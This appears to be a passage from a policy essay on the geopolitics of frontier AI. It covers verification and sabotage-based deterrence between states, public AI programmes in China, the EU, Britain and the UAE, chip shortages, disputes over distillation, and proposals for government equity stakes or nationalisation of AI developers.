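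Verification is a harder problem. Arms control often fails because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also reveals military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be an exception because it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. That was plausible in 2024 but is less so now, because the largest clusters train models for paying customers and developers want to automate their research for commercial reasons. Satellite images can reveal a data centre the size of Colossus 2, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a more powerful model.

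For the same reason, a government that wanted to hold back would have to restrain its own firms as well as decline to start a Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman's model leaves out the need to restrain firms. Their argument works well against racing purely for the country's safety, but it doesn't show that an agreement is achievable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

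### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the same fear of a rival's superintelligence but relies more on threats than on trust. It proposes a regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which countries threaten to sabotage any AI project that endangers their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that a country would begin with mild measures and escalate if its rival ignored them. Its main target would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. Inspections could come later, because a country that fears sabotage has a reason to accept them. In the payoff table, a credible threat makes racing alone less valuable, so even a government that wants dominance might hold back.

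Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that stopping a programme costs about as much as suffering an attack on it, because the country loses the programme either way. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, then racing is worth (1 − s)V more than stopping, which is positive unless sabotage is certain to work. To deter a racer, an attack must also impose some extra cost K, large enough that

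sK > (1 − s)V

With s = 0.8, K must be more than a quarter of V. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a racer would have to pay for protected facilities and would face further escalation. Both would count toward K, but nobody knows whether they would be large enough. If most of K comes from the risk of military escalation, the plan relies on the danger it is meant to reduce.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either country would gain a decisive advantage while the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into an enormous one. They also respond to the complaint that the plan lacks clear red lines, arguing that the United States deters cyberattacks on its power grid without specifying exactly what would provoke a response.

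Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, later divided the prediction into three parts and gave each a probability, conditional on the ones before. China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70%), it delays the American effort by at least six months through sabotage (60%), and the United States backs down (60%). Together these give

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

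These probabilities are one person's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 15% if each probability were ten percentage points lower, and 39% if each were ten points higher.

Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with the best reason for treating AI as a national security matter, which is to protect developers' weights from thieves. MAIM works only if AI projects stay visible and vulnerable. Delaney writes that its supporters might want policies such as placing data centres far from towns and not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity. A developer that left itself open to Chinese intelligence would probably be open to criminals as well. Many data centres also serve ordinary customers, so an attack on a training run could interrupt a hospital's software. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers did harden their projects against cyberattacks, countries could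 threaten them only with missiles, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that countries rely on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A country can start building resilience without anyone else's agreement. For example, repairing a power grid's software protects the grid against China, criminals and runaway AI agents, and gives no rival a reason to strike first.

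### How oversight looks from abroad

Deterrence and restraint both require governments to judge each other's intentions, but a government's oversight of its AI firms is easy to misread. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts regard the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let private safety commitments constrain it. They could also cite the former NSA director on OpenAI's board and Biden's use of a Korean War defence law to collect information about models. American analysts often treat Beijing's influence over its developers as de facto nationalisation, though The Cairo Review finds no evidence that those developers are deeply involved with the Chinese military.

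A rule that makes developers show new models to the government could serve either safety or military purposes. Suppose an analyst in Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that American developers are part of a weapons programme. The analyst puts the probability of such a rule at 90% if the programme exists and 60% if the government has only ordinary safety concerns. Seeing the rule therefore multiplies the odds of a programme by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the analyst's estimate to 39%. Three independent signals of this strength would raise it from 30% to 59%, even though each is weak evidence and all three may have innocent explanations. An analyst in Washington can make the same calculation about China.

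Translation makes this worse because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In the Chinese policy texts that Guo and Zhang analysed, the word most strongly associated with it was "stability". A Chinese official who announces an *anquan* review of a model may be worried about faulty software, political unrest or foreign spies, but an English translator has to choose between "safety" and "security".

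A government can reduce suspicion by doing things that a weapons programme would be unlikely to do, such as publishing the rules for pre-release testing and giving a civilian agency the main role. The Trump administration did the opposite in both cases. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international body for AI safety, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could include China. The Cairo Review recommends a narrow agenda of advance notice about models with dangerous cyberattack or biological capabilities, shared incident reports and a crisis channel. Governments could exchange such warnings without handing over weights or test questions. They would still have to admit to a rival that something had gone wrong, which is difficult for officials who have told the public that the rival threatens their country's survival.

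## How China, Europe and the Gulf states divide the roles

Governments also misread each other because the relationship between government and firms differs from country to country. China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies, but the state has many more ways to direct them than the US government has to direct American developers. In the United Arab Emirates, the national security adviser chairs the largest AI firm. Google DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI developer, has belonged to an American company since 2014.

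### Four types of public AI

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares national programmes that build or buy AI resources, from chips to finished applications, and identifies four types.

| Type | What the government does | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | gets compute or models from firms | India's programme offers over 18,000 chips, which ten companies were to supply and still own | officials depend on the firms and learn little themselves |
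| Networked collaboration | funds universities and non-profits, which make the technical choices | Canada's three AI institutes | such networks struggle to match the scale of large firms |
| State-corporate fusion | invests in firms or steers them | China, the UAE | it is hard to tell public benefit from private gain |
| Public options | builds and runs its own service alongside private ones | Japan's ABCI supercomputer | it needs money and expertise for many years |

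Many countries mix the types. Japan runs its ABCI supercomputer itself and sells time on it to both companies and academics, with a minimum purchase of about $1,400. India chose to outsource because it is quick, but it gives work to the cheapest suppliers first, which may favor those with old chips.

Sitaraman and Parek count only what governments provide, so they leave out regulation. Their types therefore describe China and the Gulf states better than Europe, where regulation is the state's strongest means of influence.

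### How China steers firms it doesn't own

A start-up in Hangzhou that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first pass a security assessment and register the model with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The company also needs chips, which it might rent from a state-backed computing centre with a city subsidy. Its first large customer may be a state-owned bank, and a provincial fund may invest in it. Officials can hold up the company's launch, compute, sales or funding without the state ever taking it over.

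National plans set priorities for all these officials. The "AI Plus" policy promotes AI use throughout industry and public services. The Cairo Review reports that the agency supervising the central government's companies has pushed them to invest in compute and support open-source projects. The current five-year plan provides for model evaluation, government purchases of computing services, and a national system to monitor and allocate computing capacity.

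Where the state does own part of a company, its share can be tiny. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

Sitaraman and Parek class China as state-corporate fusion, partly because national and local governments supply so much of the capital for AI start-ups. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" instead. Fusion fits the state-owned telecoms companies that build data centres, but steering better describes DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund.

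Beijing could seize a developer more easily than Washington could, but it might lose the benefit of the developer's best engineers. They joined private firms for the pay, the freedom to experiment and the contact with researchers abroad. If they left, or had to spend their time reporting to officials, the developer could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. Chinese policy documents suggest that officials know this, since the documents strongly emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between firms and research institutes.

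Beijing has also seen heavy intervention hurt its technology companies. Regulators stopped a huge share sale by the payments company Ant Group in 2020 and fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year. Alibaba's shares lost most of their value within two years, partly because of a weak economy. The government has since tried to reassure entrepreneurs, most formally with a 2025 law promoting private business.

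According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might go further in a war over Taiwan, after a serious accident, or if an indispensable firm ignored guidance. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licences and compulsory access for officials. It might also go further if it lost control over compute, for instance because developers came to rely on clusters abroad. The American rule on remote access makes this less likely, because a developer that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia has to find them at home, where officials have more say over who gets them. Washington's controls may therefore give Beijing more power over Chinese developers.

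### China's shortage of chips

China has abundant electricity and builds data centres quickly, but it makes far fewer advanced chips than it needs. One of its largest AI sites is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The area is one of the hubs of "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a state programme to move computing from the crowded east to regions with more land and energy.

Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Satellite photographs can't show the chips, so they measured the cooling units, which indicate how much heat a building can shed and therefore how much power its computers can draw. The four buildings with dense cooling could support 286 MW of computing equipment. Three were operating and, with an allowance for empty racks, using about 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei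 Horinger*.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips Horinger contained. They estimated that it held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly 76% of an H100's performance, and 8,000 of an older type. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. They searched widely and found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

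Horinger uses about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. China can use extra electricity to make up for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of chips. By the training-time formula given earlier, Horinger would need almost a year for a run of 10^27 operations, compared with 26 days at Colossus 2. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model with roughly that much compute, but it would have trouble finding compute for experiments beforehand and for serving customers afterwards, because both need the same chips.

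The shortage will probably last. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and export controls limit China's supply. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but still a ninth of the computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) also forecasts that Huawei will improve a great deal by 2030 without catching up.

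Chinese developers are short of money too. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. But more money would not buy many more chips while the controls last. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, named computing scale as China's most significant disadvantage.

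### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers are short of compute, and distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, reduces how much they need. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

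Distillation is indeed standard, and no law forbids it as such. American developers use it to make small models from their own large ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors, and China didn't address in its reply how its companies obtained the outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If so, they broke a contract, which is normally a matter for lawyers, not security agencies. American developers are also poorly placed to complain, since they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission.

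The governments also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's figures would yield 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text used to pre-train the Swiss model Apertus. That is far too little to replace pre-training, for which a developer still needs its own chips, but it could replace much of the expensive human work in post-training.

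These numbers make "one factor among several" the more plausible description, though the agencies may know of much larger operations. Anthropic wants policymakers to disrupt distillation and tighten chip controls so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028, and it would gain commercially from both measures.

### Europe's rules and its gigafactories

The European Union has about 450 million consumers, and developers anywhere in the world must follow EU law to sell to them. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, protect its weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for a breach.

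Grok 4 exceeds that threshold fifty times over. Most models that exceed it are American or Chinese, and the main European developer, Mistral in Paris, is much smaller than its American rivals. The EU can therefore require safety work that US federal law doesn't, but it can't make foreign developers offer their models in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty.

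Europe's other strength is public research. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, has deployed 12 supercomputers. One of them, JUPITER in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC also oversees 19 "AI factories", which offer start-ups computing power and advice. This networked collaboration works well for research far below the frontier.

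On 30 July 2026, the EU opened bidding for up to seven "AI gigafactories" for frontier models. Four sites would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each, and three would have at least 100,000 each (Open Future, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*, 2026). Of the €30 billion total, €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, 2026).

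The EU has committed only €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on an EU budget that governments haven't yet agreed on, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

Public bodies promise this money for computing time once a site opens, not for construction up front. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment. For a site with €4 billion of equipment, the EU would buy at most €680 million of computing time. If member states bought the same amount, the operator would have €1.36 billion in guaranteed sales, about a third of the equipment's cost. It would have to earn the rest from other customers.

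Those customers may be American, since the tender allows large foreign cloud companies to act as anchor customers. The services these companies sell from the site may be exempt from the tender's sovereignty conditions. The chips will also come largely from the United States, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. In Sitaraman and Parek's terms, the gigafactories look more like outsourced provision than a public option, because private consortia will run the machines and governments will buy time on them.

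In October, after receiving no bids, the organisers moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). They later extended the deadline for one of the two lots to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the other lot remained 3 December.

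Companies are still forming and leaving consortia. In November, Nokia, Telia and three other firms teamed up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). In early December, Vodafone and Ionos left a German consortium led by the construction company Hochtief (Seyfferth, 2026, *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*).

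Even if all seven sites open, Europe will remain well behind. Together they would have at least 600,000 chips. With current Nvidia chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, that would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, only about a third more than Colossus 2 alone had in August 2026. EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants the sites running within 18 months, so they would open in 2028 at the earliest. Newer chips would increase the sites' computing power, but Europe's competitors would be able to use them too.

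Open Future questions whether Europe needs such sites, since the plan assumes that European demand will grow and will be for very large clusters. The slow bidding gives that doubt some support. But no European developer can train a frontier model without such a cluster, so if Europe waits for proof of demand before building one, it could wait indefinitely.

### Britain

Britain has strong universities, the AI Security Institute and most of DeepMind's researchers, but DeepMind's owner in California receives its profits and makes the final decisions. The government's own compute is modest. Its AI Research Resource began with about £500 million for machines at Bristol and Cambridge. Bristol's Isambard-AI, the larger of the two, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips and would take about seven years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. Cambridge's Dawn uses Intel chips because its designers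 didn't want to depend on Nvidia's proprietary software.

In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a large machine at Edinburgh. In June 2025 it promised £750 million for an Edinburgh machine, and a month later it announced up to £2 billion for public compute by 2030. Academics who had planned around the original machine lost about a year.

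### The Gulf's exchange of energy for chips

The Gulf monarchies have capital, land and cheap energy, but they design no leading AI chips and train few AI specialists. In the UAE the same families govern the country and invest in its companies. The president's brother, who is also the national security adviser, chairs G42, the main AI firm, and Mubadala, a state investment fund, owns part of it. A foreign partner that negotiates with G42 is in effect also negotiating with the state.

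The UAE's government also funds a public developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models and publishes their weights. The state owned the largest early version, Falcon 180B, but the institute relied on computers rented from Amazon, an American company, to train it. Training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4.

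The UAE's largest deal is meant to bring far more of these computers to Abu Dhabi. In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, and to stop American technology from reaching third countries.

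The chips came more slowly than the announcement implied. The Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips only in November 2025, and that was about a third of the company's reported share for a single year. It equals roughly 87,500 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE was due to open in 2026.

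American companies get electricity and capital sooner than they might at home, and the UAE gets machines that export controls would otherwise keep out. The US government keeps the stronger position, because G42 will need another licence for each new generation of chips. The UAE's main protection is that American companies will have expensive equipment on its land and Gulf investors among their shareholders. Amodei told Anthropic's staff in July 2025 that the company would seek Gulf investment, although he expected it to enrich dictators. He said it would be very hard to stay at the frontier without that money.

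Researchers in the UAE have little of the collective power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. Most skilled workers are foreigners whose right to stay usually depends on having a job, and strikes are illegal. Signing a petition like "Pacing the Frontier" would be far riskier in Abu Dhabi than it was in San Francisco.

### Which input each system lacks

| System | Main types of public AI | What it has | What it lacks |
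|---|---|---|---|
| China | state-corporate fusion | engineers, electricity, quick permits | advanced chips |
| EU | networked collaboration, with outsourced provision for the gigafactories | a large market, rules, public research | large developers and committed money |
| Britain | networked collaboration | researchers and experienced testers | compute and domestic capital |
| UAE | state-corporate fusion, with a public option in Falcon | capital, energy, land | its own specialists and secure access to chips |

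Under the minimum rule, a million extra Nvidia chips would help China most, because it already has the developers and power stations to use them. In Europe, many of the chips might go to American cloud companies, because few local developers could make full use of them. Export controls therefore harm China more than a similar shortage harms Europe, and a European government that only buys hardware may gain less than it expects.

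Europe is home to the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has kept the best of these machines out of China since 2019, at the urging of the United States, but Europe hasn't used them to bargain for compute of its own. If it did, the United States could retaliate, because the machines contain essential American parts.

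## Ways to combine the three and what each costs

A government that wants more influence over frontier AI can buy from developers, supervise them, own part of them, build models with them or run its own project. Under soft nationalisation, government control grows gradually while the firms stay in private hands, whereas full nationalisation transfers them to the state. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks that democracies are unlikely to seize a developer and that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts.

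| Arrangement | Who supplies money, chips and people | Who decides on release | What it sacrifices | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contracts | firms, with the government as one customer | the firm | public control | the firm refuses a term |
| Supervised private firms | firms, while the government supplies testers | the firm, unless a regulator blocks it | some speed | the regulator is weak or captured |
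| Public ownership stakes | firms, with the government as a shareholder | the firm's board, where the state may have votes | the regulator's neutrality | officials protect the share price |
| Allied consortium | several governments and firms together | a joint board | speed and national control | partners disagree or leave |
| Single state project | the state, using the firms' chips and staff | the president or a project board | competition and openness | one error, theft or abuse of power affects everything |

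### Contracts and supervision

A purchase contract gives a government little influence over a developer with many other customers. The Pentagon's contract with xAI is worth at most about five days of the rent that Anthropic pays xAI's owner, SpaceX. The government can replace a supplier, as it did with Anthropic, but this hardly affects what developers train. A contract suits a government that mainly wants to use AI and can accept the developer's decisions about everything else.

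Supervision leaves the money, chips and staff with the firms but gives officials a say before a model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how such a system could grow in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would also submit a safety case, a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations already must. Developers would also have to protect their weights to a set standard. RAND has defined five levels of security, and in 2024 no company reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. In the last stage, regulators would authorise the release of high-risk models. A developer that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run.

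Auditors would also need to detect secret training runs. One proposal is to send cryptographic puzzles to chips chosen at random. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a run that the developer hasn't declared. If a developer secretly uses 5% of its chips, an auditor who tests n of them finds at least one with probability

1 − 0.95^n

which reaches 95% after 59 tests, however many chips the developer has. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation. The method can't find chips that the auditor doesn't know exist, so it also needs a register of chips and occasional inspections.

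Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that a system with little government involvement can last. They expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important to their armies and economies, and expect open releases to spread dangerous abilities. Release gates would answer part of this criticism, because they could stop a domestic developer, though not a foreign one, from publishing dangerous weights. They also depend on a regulator with enough skilled staff to contradict a developer, and CAISI could hardly hire those staff on its present budget.

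### Five per cent or fifty

OpenAI proposed a government stake to the White House more than a year before the idea became widely known, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had suggested a 5% stake, which would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that Altman wants every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* describes executives at Microsoft and Meta as cool towards the idea.

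A bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June would impose a 50% tax on the stock of AI companies, payable in shares. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, it covers companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics as well as models. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Altman told Sanders at a meeting that he supported the principle but not the 50% rate, Euronews (2026) reported.

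The companies would pay the tax in new shares, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. A company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to a public fund. In general, giving the government a fraction s of a company takes

s/(1 − s)

new shares for each existing one, or 1 at 50% and about 0.053 at 5%. Existing owners lose the fraction s of their holdings. For Anthropic's staff, that would be about $12 billion of shares at 5% and about $116 billion under Sanders's bill. Some might resign, since much of their pay is in shares.

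Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but the American Action Forum reads the bill as also covering any shares a company issues later. If so, raising money by selling shares would be expensive. A company that sold $10 billion of new shares to investors would have to give the fund the same number of shares for nothing. The new investors would pay less per share to account for this, and the existing private owners would lose about $5 billion to the fund. This would burden a developer that raises capital every year to pay for compute far more than a company that can pay from its profits.

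The bill's promised payments are also hard to reconcile with current spending on data centres. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, calculates that a 5% yearly dividend from the fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The dividend would total $350 billion a year. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders $700 billion a year to provide it, nearly as much as the four big cloud companies plan to invest in 2026. The fund could sell shares instead, but it would lose the votes attached to them.

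### Profit and control

A government can have either a share of a company's gains or a say in its decisions without having the other.

| Instrument | Share of gains | Say in decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | yes | none | US corporate tax, at 21% |
| Passive shares | yes | little | the US government's stake in Intel |
| Golden share | no | veto over named decisions | US Steel |
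| Voting shares and board seats | yes | broad | Sanders's bill |

The US government took a 9.9% stake in Intel in August 2025 without a board seat, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By early July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), though other chip shares had risen too. The government also has a golden share in US Steel that lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions. Deutscher says it is unclear whether officials will seek similar vetoes at AI developers.

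A 5% government stake in OpenAI would mainly share out money, which a tax on profits could do without making the government a shareholder. A golden share with a veto over releases would do more for safety than 5% of the profits, but a law covering every developer could give the government the same veto without negotiating with each one.

Sanders wants both money and control. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and appoint its representatives to company boards. With half the votes in every class of share, they could block almost any decision that needs shareholders' approval, but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass anything. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The list limits the president's choice, but an administration feuding with a developer, as the Trump administration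 was with Anthropic, would still help choose the people who vote half of that developer's shares.

Neither plan has got far. According to Axios, OpenAI's talks were very preliminary in July, and a deal with the developers would probably need an act of Congress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* explains that the Intel deal didn't need one because the government used money left over from an earlier law on chip subsidies. Wu (2026) wrote in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* on 5 November that Washington had decided it wanted a stake in AI, but Congress has not authorised it to take one. Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). It will lapse with the other pending bills when this Congress ends. Trump has discussed only voluntary stakes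 and could veto a revived version.

### When the regulator owns shares

A stake gives officials a financial reason to release a model. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and delaying its next model would lower that value by $30 billion but prevent an expected $10 billion of harm to the public. A government without shares would probably order the delay. A government with 50% would lose $15 billion on its shares, and if it compared only those two sums it would allow the release. With 5% it would lose $1.5 billion and still order the delay. If H is the harm prevented and L the loss in value, an owner of the fraction s delays the model only when

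H > sL

so a small stake distorts only close decisions. The government also loses tax revenue when it delays a profitable model, which means that even a regulator without shares isn't financially neutral. But a tax applies to every company alike, while a stake in one developer gives officials a reason to favour it over its competitors. Altman's proposal that every leading developer give 5% would remove that reason among the contributors. It would leave a bias against start-ups and foreign models, in which the government owned nothing.

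The conflict could have arisen immediately, because when the 5% offer became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. OpenAI had first raised the idea long before, so the offer wasn't simply a payment for permission, but a rival would still have had good reason to suspect that it was. According to Leddy, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government can't be neutral towards companies it owns because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them.

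Voters who received dividends from the fund would have a similar interest in growth. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, worries that a fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition. He describes how Norway invests its oil revenue in thousands of companies around the world to become less dependent on oil. A fund of AI shares would instead increase dependence on one industry, because payments to households would rise and fall with it.

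Sanders's bill is meant to keep the profit motive from prevailing. The fund's representatives on company boards would have to pursue public safety, workers' welfare and other goals even when these conflicted with the company's financial interests, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for doing so. This would protect a director who voted to delay a dangerous model. It would also make the company a worse investment, since the owners of the other half would pay for goals they didn't choose.

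The American Action Forum objects that one owner in every boardroom could lead rivals to coordinate. In ordinary markets this is a serious harm, because customers pay more and get fewer new products. But when rivals cut precautions to beat each other, the race model described earlier suggests that a shared owner has a benefit. An owner of half of every developer loses little when one overtakes another. Suppose one owner acquires half of each of two teams with enmity e = 1, and both teams give that owner's interests half the weight in their decisions. Enmity falls to 0.5, and the equilibrium level of safety, μ/(ne), rises from 0.5 to 1 when μ = 1 and teams know nothing about their capabilities. As written, the bill would give up much of this benefit, because it forbids the fund to use its votes to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct.

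A permanent government stake in a growing developer would differ from earlier American stakes, which were mostly rescues. The government took shares in a large bank in 1984 and in other banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009, but generally planned to hold them only until the crisis had passed, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks warned government equity could lead to nationalisation.

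### A consortium with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together at well-guarded sites. The partners would start with a pilot project and gradually invest more if it went well. They would then bring in the remaining corporate and national projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would give countries and companies a reason to join.

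The paper argues that such a project would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one led by a single state or a few technology companies. Several governments would have to agree before anyone used a model as a weapon, and other countries might find the project less threatening. But China might see an alliance that shares chips only with its members as more dangerous than five competing companies.

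The paper also projected in 2024 that the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents by 2030, more than almost any company could afford. The cloud companies' spending has since greatly weakened this argument, but the arguments about legitimacy and misuse don't depend on the cost.

Joint control slows decisions and can block releases. If five governments must each approve a release, and each independently approves 90% of models, only 59% (0.9^5) get through. This is an advantage when most refusals have a good reason, but a partner could also use its veto to bargain over something unrelated. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows how having many partners can delay a project. Its members supply many of the parts from their own industries. They originally planned to switch the reactor on in 2016, but it is now due to start research in 2034.

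A partner can also lose access when the project succeeds. Britain began work on an atomic bomb before the United States and merged its effort with the American one in 1943. In 1946 Congress passed an atomic energy law that ended most of the sharing, and Britain had to build its own bomb. The wartime partnership also had security problems. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation. An AI partnership would need a treaty that a later Congress couldn't easily abandon, and common rules for vetting staff.

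### A single state project

Supporters of full nationalisation have different reasons for it. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into government agencies if investors conclude that the companies can't make enough money. A collapse would also make them much cheaper to buy. Anthropic's successful share sale in November suggests that investors haven't reached that conclusion about it. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues for nationalisation because AI is dangerous, comparing it to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

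Instead of buying companies, the government could in theory use the Defense Production Act to direct so much compute to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this use of the act is contested.

Supporters of a single project argue that it would end the race between American companies. If there are five American developers and one Chinese developer, merging the Americans cuts the number of teams from six to two. By the formula μ/(ne), this makes AI safer unless enmity more than triples. If enmity rises from 0.3 to 1 because the contest is now between two governments, safety falls slightly, from 0.56 to 0.5. A merger therefore helps most if American companies already regard each other as bitter enemies and China doesn't come to see the merged project as a weapons programme.

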